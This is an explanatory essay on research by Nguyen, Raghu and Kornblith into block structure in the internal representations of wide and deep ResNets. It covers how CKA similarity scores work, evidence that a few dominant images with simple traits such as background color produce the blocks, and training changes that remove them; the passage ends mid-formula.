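# Maithra Raghu's work on the origins of block structure in neural network representations

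## Layer similarity maps and the puzzle of the blocks

Block structure is a pattern in the internal activity of large neural networks, in which many successive layers respond to the same inputs in nearly the same way. Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith, then at Google Research, described it in image classifiers in work first posted in 2020. They also found, oddly, that if the same network design is trained again from a different random start, the new network has a block too, but its layers bear little resemblance to those in the first network's block.

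In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) attributed the blocks to a small group of images that share a simple trait, such as background color. Both the group and the trait can change from one training run to the next. The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2022 and in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research the same year.

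Raghu had worked on ways of comparing layers since 2017. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) kept the directions that carry 99% of the variation in each layer, found the linear combinations of these that correlate best between two layers, and used the average correlation as a similarity score. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) refined the method by giving more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's output. The work on blocks also measures how similar layers are, but uses a different score, centered kernel alignment (CKA).

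### How the score works

When a network processes a fixed set of $n$ inputs, the activations of one layer form a matrix $X$ with one row per input and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation. A second layer gives a matrix $Y$ with the same $n$ rows but perhaps a different number of columns. One cannot compare the two matrices column by column, because there is no given correspondence between the neurons of the two layers.

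Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, got around this by first comparing inputs with each other within each layer, then comparing the layers. In linear CKA, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their rows. The matrix $K = XX^\mathsf{T}$ contains this similarity for every pair of inputs in the first layer, and $L = YY^\mathsf{T}$ does the same for the second. Both matrices are $n \times n$, however many neurons each layer has.

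The next step is centering, which subtracts the row and column means from $K$ and $L$ to give $K'$ and $L'$. This has the same effect as subtracting each neuron's average activation at the outset, and it stops a constant offset from passing for similarity. One then multiplies $K'$ and $L'$ entry by entry and adds up the products. Divided by $(n-1)^2$, the sum is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. It is large when the pairs of inputs that one layer places close together are also the pairs that the other layer places close together. Normalization turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Write $h_{XY}$ for the HSIC of the two layers, and $h_{XX}$ and $h_{YY}$ for the HSIC of each layer with itself. Then

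$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{h_{XY}}{\sqrt{h_{XX}\,h_{YY}}}$$

A similarity map is a heatmap of this score for every pair of layers, with layers ordered from input to output along both axes.

Rotating a representation leaves the score unchanged. A rotation multiplies $X$ by a matrix $Q$ with $QQ^\mathsf{T}=I$, so $XQ(XQ)^\mathsf{T}=XX^\mathsf{T}$ and every dot product stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Scaling doesn't change the score either, because multiplying every activation in the first layer by a factor $a$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $a^2$.

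Researchers disagree about how much a similarity score should ignore, and Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) lay out the dispute in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Raghu and her coauthors argued in 2017 that a score should ignore any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others, because the next layer of the network could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such a score rates all full-rank representations as equivalent when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. They also argued that the size of a direction matters to training, because gradient descent learns along large directions first.

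Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random starts and checked how often a layer's best match in another copy was the layer at the same position. They report 99.3% for linear CKA, against at most 15.1% for SVCCA and 11.1% for its 2018 successor. That is a good reason to use CKA for comparing training runs. But CKA gives more weight to larger directions, so a single very large one can determine the score, and this matters a great deal for the blocks.

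Holding all the activations of a wide network for a whole test set takes a lot of memory, so Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, averaged the HSIC terms over minibatches of 256 images, going through the test set ten times. The plain formula is unreliable on small batches because its sum includes the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself and push the estimate upward, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance*. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for unrelated random matrices that comes to $p/(p+n+1)$ for two layers of $p$ neurons each and $n$ inputs. With 256 inputs and 4,096 neurons that is about 0.94, when the right answer is close to 0.

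Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith therefore used an unbiased estimator of HSIC, which sets the diagonals to zero and adds correction terms, so that the score no longer depends on the batch size. They proved that the average over batches converges to the value for the full dataset. The correction applies to the HSIC terms but not to their ratio, CKA, which Xiong and colleagues proved has no unbiased estimator.

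### Why one direction can settle the score

A layer represents each input as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The $n$ inputs form a cloud, and the first principal component (first PC) is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. An input's coordinate along a component is called its projection.

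The list $\mathbf{u}_X^i$ contains the $n$ inputs' coordinates on the $i$-th component of $X$, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_X^i$ is proportional to the variance along that component. Because the list has one entry per input, one can compare it across layers of different widths. In this literature, two layers have similar first PCs when their lists for the first component are similar, meaning that both layers spread the inputs out in a similar way along their directions of greatest variance.

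The centered matrix $K'$ is the sum of the pieces $\lambda_X^i\,\mathbf{u}_X^i(\mathbf{u}_X^i)^\mathsf{T}$, and $L'$ breaks up in the same way. Multiplying one piece of $K'$ with one piece of $L'$, entry by entry, and adding up gives the two variances times the squared dot product of the two lists. Call that dot product $c_{ij}$ for the $i$-th component of $X$ and the $j$-th of $Y$. Since both lists have length one, it is the cosine of the angle between them. Linear CKA then takes a form that Kornblith and colleagues derived in 2019:

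$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}^2\,\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2\;\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Every component of one layer meets every component of the other, and each meeting counts in proportion to the product of the two variances. Suppose now that the first PC is dominant in both layers, with a variance that dwarfs the rest. Only the term with $i=j=1$ survives on top, and the bottom shrinks to $\lambda_X^1\lambda_Y^1$. The variances cancel, leaving

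$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx c_{11}^2,$$

the squared cosine of the angle between the two first PCs.

The first PC can have this effect with far less than all of the variance, because the score depends on squared variances. Suppose that in each of two layers, the first PC explains half the variance and fifty other components share the rest equally. If the first PCs coincide and everything else is unrelated, the score is $0.25/0.255$, or 0.98. If the first PCs are at right angles and the other fifty components match perfectly, the score is 0.02, so the layers appear almost completely dissimilar on a similarity map even though they agree on half of their variance.

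### What the 2021 experiments found

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith introduced the blocks in a study of network width and depth, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021. They trained ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add the input of a small group of layers to that group's output. The training data came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small color photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the deep networks had 32 to 164 convolutional layers at standard width, and the wide ones had 14 to 38 layers and up to ten times the standard number of channels. For the similarity maps, they trained each design with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the training data.

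Maps of the smaller networks show a checkerboard because activations just after a shortcut rejoins the main path resemble each other more than they resemble the activations in between. As the networks get wider or deeper, a large square of high similarity scores appears, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. Its size and position vary with the seed, but it appeared in every run of the deep design and the wide design whose maps were compared across seeds. Wide networks without shortcuts also have this square, so the shortcuts cannot be its whole cause.

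Whether a block appears seems to depend on a network's capacity relative to the data and the task, not on its size alone. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the network designs fixed and cut the training set, leaving the balance of classes unchanged, blocks appeared in narrower and shallower networks that had none with the full data. On the full CIFAR-100 set, deep networks needed more layers than on CIFAR-10 before a block appeared. The researchers describe the block as a feature of heavily overparameterized networks, those with large capacity for the amount of training data.

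They then connected the blocks to the formula above. In networks with a block, the first PC explains a large fraction of the variance in the block's layers, and a map of squared cosines between first PCs looks much like the CKA map. In networks without a block, the first PC explains little of the variance and the two maps do not match. Removing the first PC from every layer before computing CKA nearly eliminates the block but hardly changes the maps of small networks. This experiment is the most convincing because it removes the component instead of only observing it.

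The layers in a block pass one dominant component along, but they do more than copy their input, because their activation functions switch on and off about as often as those elsewhere in the network. They add little to the task, though. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict an image's class from the activations of a single layer. The probes' accuracy climbs steadily from layer to layer in networks without a block, but barely improves inside a block. The researchers also deleted groups of layers one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the shortcuts in place. In networks with a block, deletions in the middle stage reduced accuracy only slightly, and the drop varied between seeds with the size and clarity of the block. Nguyen (2021), in a Google Research post also titled *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, took this as a sign that such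 layers may refine the representation less efficiently than expected.

Kornblith and colleagues had seen something similar in 2019, in a plain convolutional network with each layer repeated eight times. More than half of its layers closely resembled the last one, and probe accuracy flattened out less than halfway through. But that network was less accurate than its shallower versions. The ResNets with blocks do not show this loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the 38-layer ResNet reaches 93.8% test accuracy at standard width and 95.7% at ten times the width.

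The 2021 paper also compares the errors of wide and deep networks. A hundred 62-layer networks and a hundred 14-layer networks of double width had the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they tended to get different images wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, wide networks were slightly more accurate on scenes (74.9% against 74.6% for one group of classes) and deep networks on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%). These comparisons group networks by shape, not by whether they have a block, so they provide little evidence about how a block affects a network's predictions.

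### The contradiction

The last result of the 2021 paper prompted a second paper. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith compared networks of the same design trained from different seeds. For small networks, the cross-seed maps looked much like the map of a single network. In wide and deep networks, the layers outside the block still showed some similarity across seeds, but the layers inside it were highly dissimilar. By the formula, the first PCs of the layers inside the block must point in different directions, so each run has its own dominant component.

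This was unexpected because Kornblith and colleagues had found in 2019 that networks trained from different initializations develop similar large principal components, and had used this to argue for a similarity score that takes those components into account. Their study and one by Morcos and colleagues had also found that wider networks end up more alike.

The 2018 work also suggests that the blocks could come from overfitting. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were clearly more similar to each other than the memorizing networks were. The memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels. If disagreement between runs is a sign of memorization, a component that differs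 with every seed looks like overfitting to noise, which one would expect in heavily overparameterized networks.

Within a single network, however, the component looks like a real signal about the images, because layer after layer preserves it while transforming its input nonlinearly. The networks also classify new images well, which networks trained on shuffled labels cannot do.

Persistence through many layers is weak evidence of a useful signal, because shortcuts carry activations forward whether or not they are useful. Blocks also appear in networks without shortcuts, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Disagreement between seeds is weak evidence of noise if the data contain several real patterns and each run settles on a different one. Similarity scores cannot separate these possibilities, because they reduce the activations for thousands of images to one number per pair of layers.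 Telling them apart requires checking which images lie far out along the first principal component.

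## Evidence from trained networks that a few images produce the blocks

In their 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues ran the test images through trained ResNets and plotted how far each image lies along the first principal component of a given layer. In networks with a block, the histogram has two separate humps. Most images have small projections, but a few have projections that are orders of magnitude larger than the median. They call these images dominant datapoints.

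Dominant images look alike. In one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10, those with the largest projections all have blue backgrounds, though the shade varies. In another ResNet-164, which differs only in its random seed, they have white backgrounds. Within each network, the same kind of image dominates at layer 250 and at layer 500. (The layer numbers go well past 164 because the researchers count the activations before and after each normalization step, activation function and shortcut as separate layers.)

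Networks without a block have no such group. Their histograms have a single hump, and the images with the largest projections change from one layer to the next.

All of these images come from the test set, so the networks were not trained on them. This is evidence against the idea that the first PC reflects memorized training images. A network can only distinguish new images by a trait they share, such as a blue background, though that trait may be of little use for telling classes apart.

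The evidence at this stage comes partly from inspecting images by eye. The paper shows the most extreme images and describes what they have in common, but doesn't report how many other test images have blue backgrounds and small projections. The histograms therefore establish that a small, distinct group exists, but only suggest that background color defines it.

### How a few images can settle the score

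A small group of inputs can dominate a layer's variance if it lies far enough from the rest. If a share $p$ of the inputs lies at a distance $d$ from the others, all in the same direction, the gap between the two groups contributes a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$ along that direction. When $p$ is small, this variance grows roughly in proportion to $p$ but with the square of the distance.

Suppose that 2% of inputs lie 100 units from the rest, and that the ordinary variation among inputs, summed over all directions, is 10. The gap contributes

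$$0.02 \times 0.98 \times 100^2 = 196,$$

so this one direction holds about 196 of a total variance of 206, or 95%. At the same distance, one input in a thousand would be enough to account for half the variance.

When the first PC is this dominant, the CKA score depends almost entirely on it. For example, two layers might each have 90% of their variance in the first PC and 1% in each of ten minor PCs. If the layers share only the first PC, the score is $0.81/0.811$, or about 0.999. If they share all ten minor PCs but not the first, it is $0.001/0.811$, or about 0.001.

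Two layers in the same block are close to the first of these cases. Each layer's projections on the first PC do little more than separate the dominant images, which share one value, from the rest, which share another. When the same images dominate both layers, the two sets of projections nearly match and the score approaches 1, regardless of how the layers represent the remaining images.

Two training runs are close to the other case. Suppose that blue-background images dominate in one network and white-background images in the other, and that the two groups don't overlap and each make up a fraction $p = 0.02$ of the test set. The cosine between the two lists is then $-p/(1-p)$, or about −0.02, and its square is 0.0004. The cross-seed map will show almost no similarity even if the two networks arrange the other 96% of the images identically. If the groups shared half their members, the squared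 cosine would rise to about 0.24.

This resolves the contradiction from the 2021 paper. The first PC persists through a block because the same images lie far from the rest in every layer, and it differs between runs because each run has its own group of such images. Neither fact requires the component to be noise. Because of this difference between runs, a low CKA score between two of them is poor evidence that they represent ordinary images differently. Davari et al. (2023) show more generally, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, that one can often change a CKA score without much change in what a network does.

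### Removing the dominant images

If dominant images produce the block, it should disappear when the similarity map is computed without them. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on three ResNet-164s trained from different seeds. They dropped the test images with the largest projections on the first principal component of layer 300 and recomputed the map from the rest, without retraining or altering the networks.

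Dropping the top 10% of images (1,000 of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set) erased the block in all three networks and greatly reduced the share of variance that the first PC explains. In one network, dropping the top 1% (100 images) was enough. Although the ranking came from a single layer, the block disappeared in all its layers, as one would expect if the same images dominate throughout.

Deleting the inputs with the largest projections on a component shrinks that component to some extent whatever its origin, so shrinkage alone doesn't show that a distinct group of inputs produced it. The result has to be compared with how much the component would shrink if no such group existed.

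Suppose the projections followed a bell curve and the first PC again held 90% of the variance. Deleting the 10% of images with the largest projections in either direction would reduce the variance along that component by about 38%, but the component would still hold 85% of the remaining variance. If only 1% were deleted, it would hold 89%. With ten equal minor components, two layers that shared this first PC would still score above 0.99 in both cases, and the block would remain.

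The method doesn't guarantee this result. A trait that varied smoothly across the whole test set would have survived the deletion, and the block disappears only if a small part of the data holds most of the variance. In the example with 2% of inputs at 100 units, deleting that 2% removes all 196 units of variance that the gap contributes. The run in which deleting 1% is enough is therefore especially strong evidence.

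The paper does not report a control that removes the same number of images at random. Such a control would be useful, but the first PC would still explain about as much variance as before. If 200 of 10,000 images are dominant, removing 10% of the images at random would leave about 180 dominant images among 9,000, which is still 2%.

A stricter control would remove from one network's evaluation data the images that dominate in another. If a network whose dominant images have blue backgrounds kept its block after losing the images that dominate in the "white" network, we could be more confident that the specific group matters, and not just the loss of visually simple images. The paper doesn't report this test either. In the abstract of the journal version, Nguyen and colleagues make the same claims as in the preprint and mention no additional control. The journal, TMLR, dates that version to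 December 2022 in its *Accepted papers* list, which links to code for many papers but not this one, so anyone wanting to run the missing controls may have to rebuild the experiment.

The proportion of dominant images varies between networks. In an appendix, Nguyen and colleagues show the pairwise similarities within a random batch of 128 test images. Two of these images (1.6%) are dominant in a ResNet-164, and 14 (11%) are dominant in a 38-layer ResNet with ten times the standard width. One batch gives only a rough estimate, but 11% is too large a share to describe as a few outliers. For the wide network, the researchers also removed 20% of the images, and the maps looked only modestly different from those with 10% removed.

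The large bright square on a similarity map disappears when the dominant images are removed, so for most inputs, the layers in a block are not doing nearly the same thing. The 2021 experiments also found that the accuracy of linear probes hardly improves inside a block. Because this accuracy is averaged over the whole test set, errors on the dominant 2% of images cannot by themselves account for the plateau. The dominant images explain the high similarity scores, but the removal test leaves open why the layers in a block add so little to classification.

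### Large activations and solid-color images

The researchers next compared the activation norms of dominant images with the median norm in a random batch, layer by layer. An image's activation norm in a layer is the length of the vector of activations it produces there. In the layers of the block, dominant images have norms much larger than the median. Across the test images, the norm is also highly correlated with the size of the projection on the first PC.

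The activations of different dominant images point in similar directions, so their variance accumulates along one component. Large norms alone would not have this effect, because if each image's activations pointed in a different direction, the extra variance would be spread over many components.

Linear CKA amplifies the effect because a dot product grows with the length of both vectors. If two images have activation vectors ten times the usual length, their dot product is about a hundred times that of two ordinary images whose vectors are similarly aligned. CKA multiplies the two layers' dot products for each pair of images, so a pair with vectors this long in both layers contributes about ten thousand times as much as an ordinary pair, ignoring the effect of centering.

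To test whether background color is what matters, the researchers made synthetic images by repeating the top left pixel of an image over the whole frame. This leaves a square of approximately the background color, with no object, outline or texture.

These squares produced even larger activations than the dominant photographs they came from, but the color that produced them differed between networks. In the ResNet-164 whose dominant images have blue backgrounds, solid blue strongly activated the layers, while solid white produced considerably smaller activations. The opposite happened in the ResNet-164 whose dominant images have white backgrounds. Solid green did not strongly activate either network.

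Here the researchers changed the picture and left the network alone, which adds evidence that the removal test can't provide. In that test, they picked images by their projections and then measured the effect on the first PC, so the selection and the outcome were closely linked. The prediction for the changed picture could easily have failed. If the relevant trait had been a particular shape against a blue background, removing the shape should have made the activations smaller.

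The response to a solid square depends on both its color and the training run. The same white square produced large activations in one network and much smaller ones in the other, and green had little effect in both. Solid squares are all unlike anything in the training data, so these differences rule out the simpler explanation that any such image produces extreme activations.

The experiment shows only that a color is enough to produce the large activations. It measures activation norms, not similarity maps, and the paper does not report whether adding solid-color images to the evaluation data would create or strengthen a block. The evidence linking the large activations to the block comes from the removal test and the algebra of the score.

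### Other datasets and shifted test images

The effect of background color could be peculiar to the small photographs in CIFAR-10, so the researchers repeated parts of the analysis on CIFAR-100 and on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue used to train cancer detectors. They were interested in medical imaging because large networks are common there and data are expensive.

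For CIFAR-100, where blocks appear only in deeper networks, the researchers added ResNets with 218 and 224 layers. The 224-layer network again had a small group of images with very large projections. On the tissue scans, 80 layers were enough to produce a block. One ResNet-80 responded most strongly to scans with a clear pink background. In the layers of its block, from about layer 200 onward, a solid pink square produced larger activations than the scans did. Some dominant scans instead shared large dark spots, so the trait need not be a background color.

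The list of traits is short and comes from inspecting images from a few networks. All the examples are simple and visible at a glance, perhaps partly because such traits are the easiest for a person to recognize in a row of pictures. The paper has no automatic test for what a group of dominant images has in common.

The researchers also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and computed their similarity maps on other data. The blocks remained on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10 but whose photographs come from the same collection process. The maps looked very different on the tissue scans.

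The dominant-image account could explain this result. A map can show a block only if the evaluation data include images that strongly activate the block's layers. Such images should be about as common in CIFAR-100 as in CIFAR-10, but tissue scans have different colors and textures and may lack them. However, the paper does not identify the dominant images in each of these datasets, and such a large change of data could alter the activations in other ways. The comparison does show that a block depends on both the trained network and the images used to examine it.

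### Whether the blocks depend on the kernel

Since linear CKA gives so much weight to long activation vectors, the blocks might be a product of the score. The researchers checked this by changing the kernel, the rule that measures how similar two inputs are within a layer. The linear kernel is the dot product. The cosine kernel divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle between them. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends on the distance between two vectors and falls toward zero as they move apart:

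$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The researchers tried six widths, from 0.2 to 10 times the median distance between inputs in a layer.

A made-up example shows how the three kernels differ. Two dominant images have activation vectors pointing the same way, with lengths 100 and 140, while ordinary images have vectors of length 10 that typically lie 14 units apart. The linear kernel gives the dominant pair a similarity of 14,000, compared with at most 100 for an ordinary pair. The cosine kernel gives the dominant pair a 1, the highest possible value, but an ordinary pair can reach that too. With $\sigma$ set to 14, the RBF kernel treats the dominant images as very dissimilar because their vectors are 40 units apart. It gives them a similarity of about 0.02, compared with about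 0.61 for a typical ordinary pair.

The trained networks follow this pattern in layers inside a block. With the linear kernel, similarities among the dominant images are much larger than all other similarities. The cosine kernel gives high similarity within the dominant group and within the ordinary group, but low similarity between the two groups. With the RBF kernel, each dominant image has low similarity to every other image, including the other dominant ones.

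The similarity maps of a standard-width ResNet-38, which has no block, look much the same under every kernel. The maps of a ResNet-38 ten times as wide and of a ResNet-164 vary greatly with the kernel, and the blocks are especially strong under the linear kernel.

For both large networks, the researchers then removed the dominant images, again chosen by their projections on the first principal component of one layer. The blocks disappeared under every kernel that had shown them, as did most of the differences between kernels. The linear kernel could not have created the blocks alone, because changing the kernel would then have removed them. The dominant images are unusual under all three kernels, and the linear kernel turns that difference into the largest and brightest squares.

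## Evidence from training on how the blocks form and what removes them

Examining a trained network reveals which images dominate, but not when they became dominant or whether their dominance is necessary. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith therefore followed the blocks through training, then changed the training to see whether blocks would still form.

### How the blocks develop

Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the training images. During the first 100 training steps, they measured how much of the variance in each layer the first principal component explains. By about step 30, this component explains most of the variance. At 128 images per step, the network has processed only 3,840 images by then, less than a tenth of the training set, and hasn't seen any of them twice. Memorization can hardly explain a component that becomes dominant this early, although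 it isn't the same component that dominates at the end of training.

The similarity map took longer to settle. Some structure was visible after the first epoch, and the map changed little after epoch 20. In a second ResNet-110, trained from a different seed, the final shape appeared slightly later. A ResNet-164 and a ResNet-38 with ten times the standard width both had a block by epoch 10.

The block's representations and the images that dominate them keep changing long after the map has settled. When the researchers compared saved copies of each network with the finished version, the layers in the block were very different, especially for copies from the first half of training. The map doesn't show these changes because a block appears whenever successive layers share a dominant component, whichever images produce it.

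The block also doesn't move steadily toward its final form. In the ResNet-164, the researchers examined the earlier activations of one image that dominates at the end of training. The image's projection on the first PC and its activation norms drop sharply at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's representations are also very unlike the final ones. An image can therefore lose its dominance and regain it, even after four-fifths of training. In the wide ResNet-38, the tracked image had only a small projection until about epoch 90. These are single images from two networks, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

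Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to both the initial weights and the order of the training images. They point out that runs already differ near the start of training and that the dominant images continue to change afterward. This evidence doesn't separate the two causes, because each new seed changes both. The dominant images might change during training even if the network processed the whole training set at every step, which would leave no order to vary. The paper doesn't report the cleaner experiment of training several networks from the same initial weights with different data orders, and several from different weights with the same order.

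Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, followed representations for much longer, comparing each layer with itself at different points over as many as 4,000 epochs. Their maps also have bright squares, but these mark periods when one layer changed little, rather than series of similar layers. In a ResNet-18, the layers change at different times, while in a vision transformer (an image network built on attention), they change together. CKA alone can't show whether such a change affects most images or only replaces a few dominant images.

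### Training changes that remove or weaken the blocks

Because background color defines the dominant group in several CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers made color less reliable during training by randomly dropping color channels and varying the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This color augmentation weakened the blocks in large networks. Blocks had formed despite the random flips and small shifts in standard training, so not every kind of image variation is enough to weaken them. But color augmentation also makes the training data more varied overall, and blocks depend on a network's capacity relative to its data, so the added variety could explain the result. A comparison with an equally strong augmentation that leaves color unchanged would better test whether color is responsible.

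Principal component regularization targets the first PC directly, whatever trait lies behind it. At each update, the method does the following for every layer it covers:

1. It arranges the layer's activations for the current batch in a matrix with one row per image and subtracts the column means, giving $\tilde X_t$.
2. It multiplies a stored direction $\mathbf{u}_{t-1}$, which is random at the start of training, to get $\mathbf{v}_t=\tilde X_t^\mathsf{T}\tilde X_t\,\mathbf{u}_{t-1}$.
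3. It takes the length $\lambda_t=\lVert\mathbf{v}_t\rVert$ as an estimate of the variance along the first PC and stores $\mathbf{u}_t=\mathbf{v}_t/\lambda_t$ for the next update.
4. It divides $\lambda_t$ by the sum of the squared entries of $\tilde X_t$, which gives the estimated share of variance $s_t$.
5. It adds the penalty $\alpha\max(s_t-0.2,\,0)$ to the training loss.

The second step is one round of power iteration. The multiplication stretches the stored direction most along the first PC, so the direction turns toward it. If the first PC has ten times the variance of the second, one round makes the second component ten times smaller relative to the first. One would normally repeat this until the direction settled, but a single round per update can be enough here because the weights change gradually and each update starts from the previous direction. Until the direction settles,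 the estimate for a batch is too low, which makes the penalty too weak.

The regularizer penalizes a layer when its first principal component (PC) holds more than 20% of the variance. A layer at 50% gets a penalty of $0.3\alpha$, and one at 19% gets none. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at networks without blocks, and tried strengths $\alpha$ of 0.1, 1 and 10. To save time, they applied the penalty only from the second stage onward, to the outputs of the activation functions. Shrinking all the activations together doesn't reduce the penalty, because it depends on the first PC's share of the variance. The regularizer eliminated the block without requiring anyone to identify the dominant images.

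Shake-Shake regularization also eliminated the blocks at every network size the researchers examined. This method gives the network parallel branches and combines their outputs in random proportions during training. Transfer learning, which starts from weights trained on another task, only weakened the blocks, as did training with batches of 16 images instead of 128. Both methods left visible blocks in the largest networks. The smaller batches had their greatest effect on deep networks.

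The paper doesn't explain why small batches help. Batch normalization may be part of the reason. During training, it rescales each channel using the batch's mean and standard deviation. In a batch of $n$ images, no image's average activation in a channel can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. The limit is 11.3 for 128 images and 3.9 for 16, so a lone dominant image can't stand out as far in a small batch. However, reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 also makes the updates noisier and gives eight times as many per epoch, and either could matter.

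Principal component regularization, Shake-Shake regularization and transfer learning also made separate runs more similar on the cross-seed maps. The paper does not include this comparison for color augmentation or small batches. Because unrelated dominant PCs keep the similarity score near zero, weakening them can raise the score even if the networks represent ordinary images no more alike than before. One could test this by removing both runs' dominant images from the test set and checking whether normally trained networks then score as high as those trained with the three methods.

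### Accuracy without a block

The 2021 experiments suggested that the layers in a block are largely redundant, so preventing the block might let a network use its capacity better. Nguyen and colleagues compared test accuracy with and without their regularizer for fourteen combinations of network and dataset. The small CIFAR-10 sample contains 3,000 images, or 6% of the training set.

| Training data | Depth | Width | Standard training (%) | With regularizer (%) |
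|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6% sample | 56 | 1 | 77.8 ± 0.43 | 79.2 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 6% sample | 26 | 8 | 80.1 ± 0.35 | 81.1 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 6% sample | 26 | 10 | 80.3 ± 0.31 | 81.2 ± 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 6% sample | 38 | 8 | 80.2 ± 0.36 | 80.9 ± 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 6% sample | 38 | 10 | 80.3 ± 0.41 | 81.4 ± 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 110 | 1 | 94.3 ± 0.08 | 94.4 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 164 | 1 | 94.4 ± 0.08 | 94.5 ± 0.06 |
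| CIFAR-10, full | 26 | 10 | 95.8 ± 0.09 | 96.0 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 38 | 8 | 95.7 ± 0.09 | 95.8 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 38 | 10 | 95.7 ± 0.16 | 95.9 ± 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 218 | 1 | 74.1 ± 0.31 | 75.1 ± 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 224 | 1 | 74.0 ± 0.35 | 75.2 ± 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 38 | 8 | 79.8 ± 0.15 | 80.6 ± 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 38 | 10 | 80.5 ± 0.17 | 81.1 ± 0.24 |

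The paper's caption describes the improvements as consistent, and accuracy is higher with the regularizer in every row. The gains range from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and the small CIFAR-10 sample. On the full CIFAR-10 set, they are only 0.1 or 0.2 points, which corresponds to 10 to 20 of the 10,000 test images.

Nguyen and colleagues don't specify what the ± values mean, and how much confidence these small gains deserve depends partly on that. If the values are standard errors of the averages, the 0.1-point gain at depth 110 is about as large as its standard error, while the 1.2-point gain on CIFAR-100 at depth 224 is about three times its standard error. If they are standard deviations across several runs, the small gains are more reliable. The regularizer's strength is also an extra setting to tune, and choosing the best of three strengths could account for a tenth of a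 point. In the main text, Nguyen and colleagues claim only that the regularizer doesn't reduce accuracy and that it brings small improvements on CIFAR-100 and with little data. The table supports this claim better than it supports a benefit everywhere.

These networks evidently don't need a block to reach their usual accuracy, but it is less clear whether the block was limiting their accuracy. The gains are largest where there are few training images per class (300 in the small sample and 500 in CIFAR-100, compared with 5,000 in full CIFAR-10). This could be because blocks do more harm when data are scarce, or because the penalty reduces overfitting in general. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a training change aimed at the block may affect accuracy in other ways.

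### Opposing signals as a possible cause

The paper does not explain why training makes a few images so prominent. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, describe a process that might explain it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using every training image at each update, and recorded the loss, a measure of error, for each image. They then picked out the images whose loss changed most in a single step and sorted them by eye.

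These images form pairs of small groups that share a strong feature but push the weights in opposite directions. For example, one group shows planes against the sky and the other shows different objects against the sky. Later in training, the most influential pairs involve more complex features, such as the wheels and headlights found on both cars and trucks.

At the start of training, a network can't yet distinguish birds from planes, but a bright blue background already produces large activations. The fastest way to reduce the loss is to use that background to predict the classes that often appear with it. Images of planes against the sky strengthen the association between sky and planes, while images of birds against the sky weaken it. These effects soon balance, and training then continues to amplify features that help with classification, including the response to sky. That response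 remains because sky is informative about the class, whereas variation unrelated to the classes would fade.

Rosenfeld and Risteski analyze a simplified version with a two-layer linear network. Its output is $c(\mathbf{b}^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_o^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{x}_o)$, where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the ordinary features and $\mathbf{x}_o$ is a strong feature present in only a small fraction $p$ of inputs. Apart from a constant, the loss is

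$$\tfrac12\lVert c\,\mathbf{b}-\boldsymbol\beta\rVert^2+\tfrac12\,m\,c^2\lVert\mathbf{b}_o\rVert^2,$$

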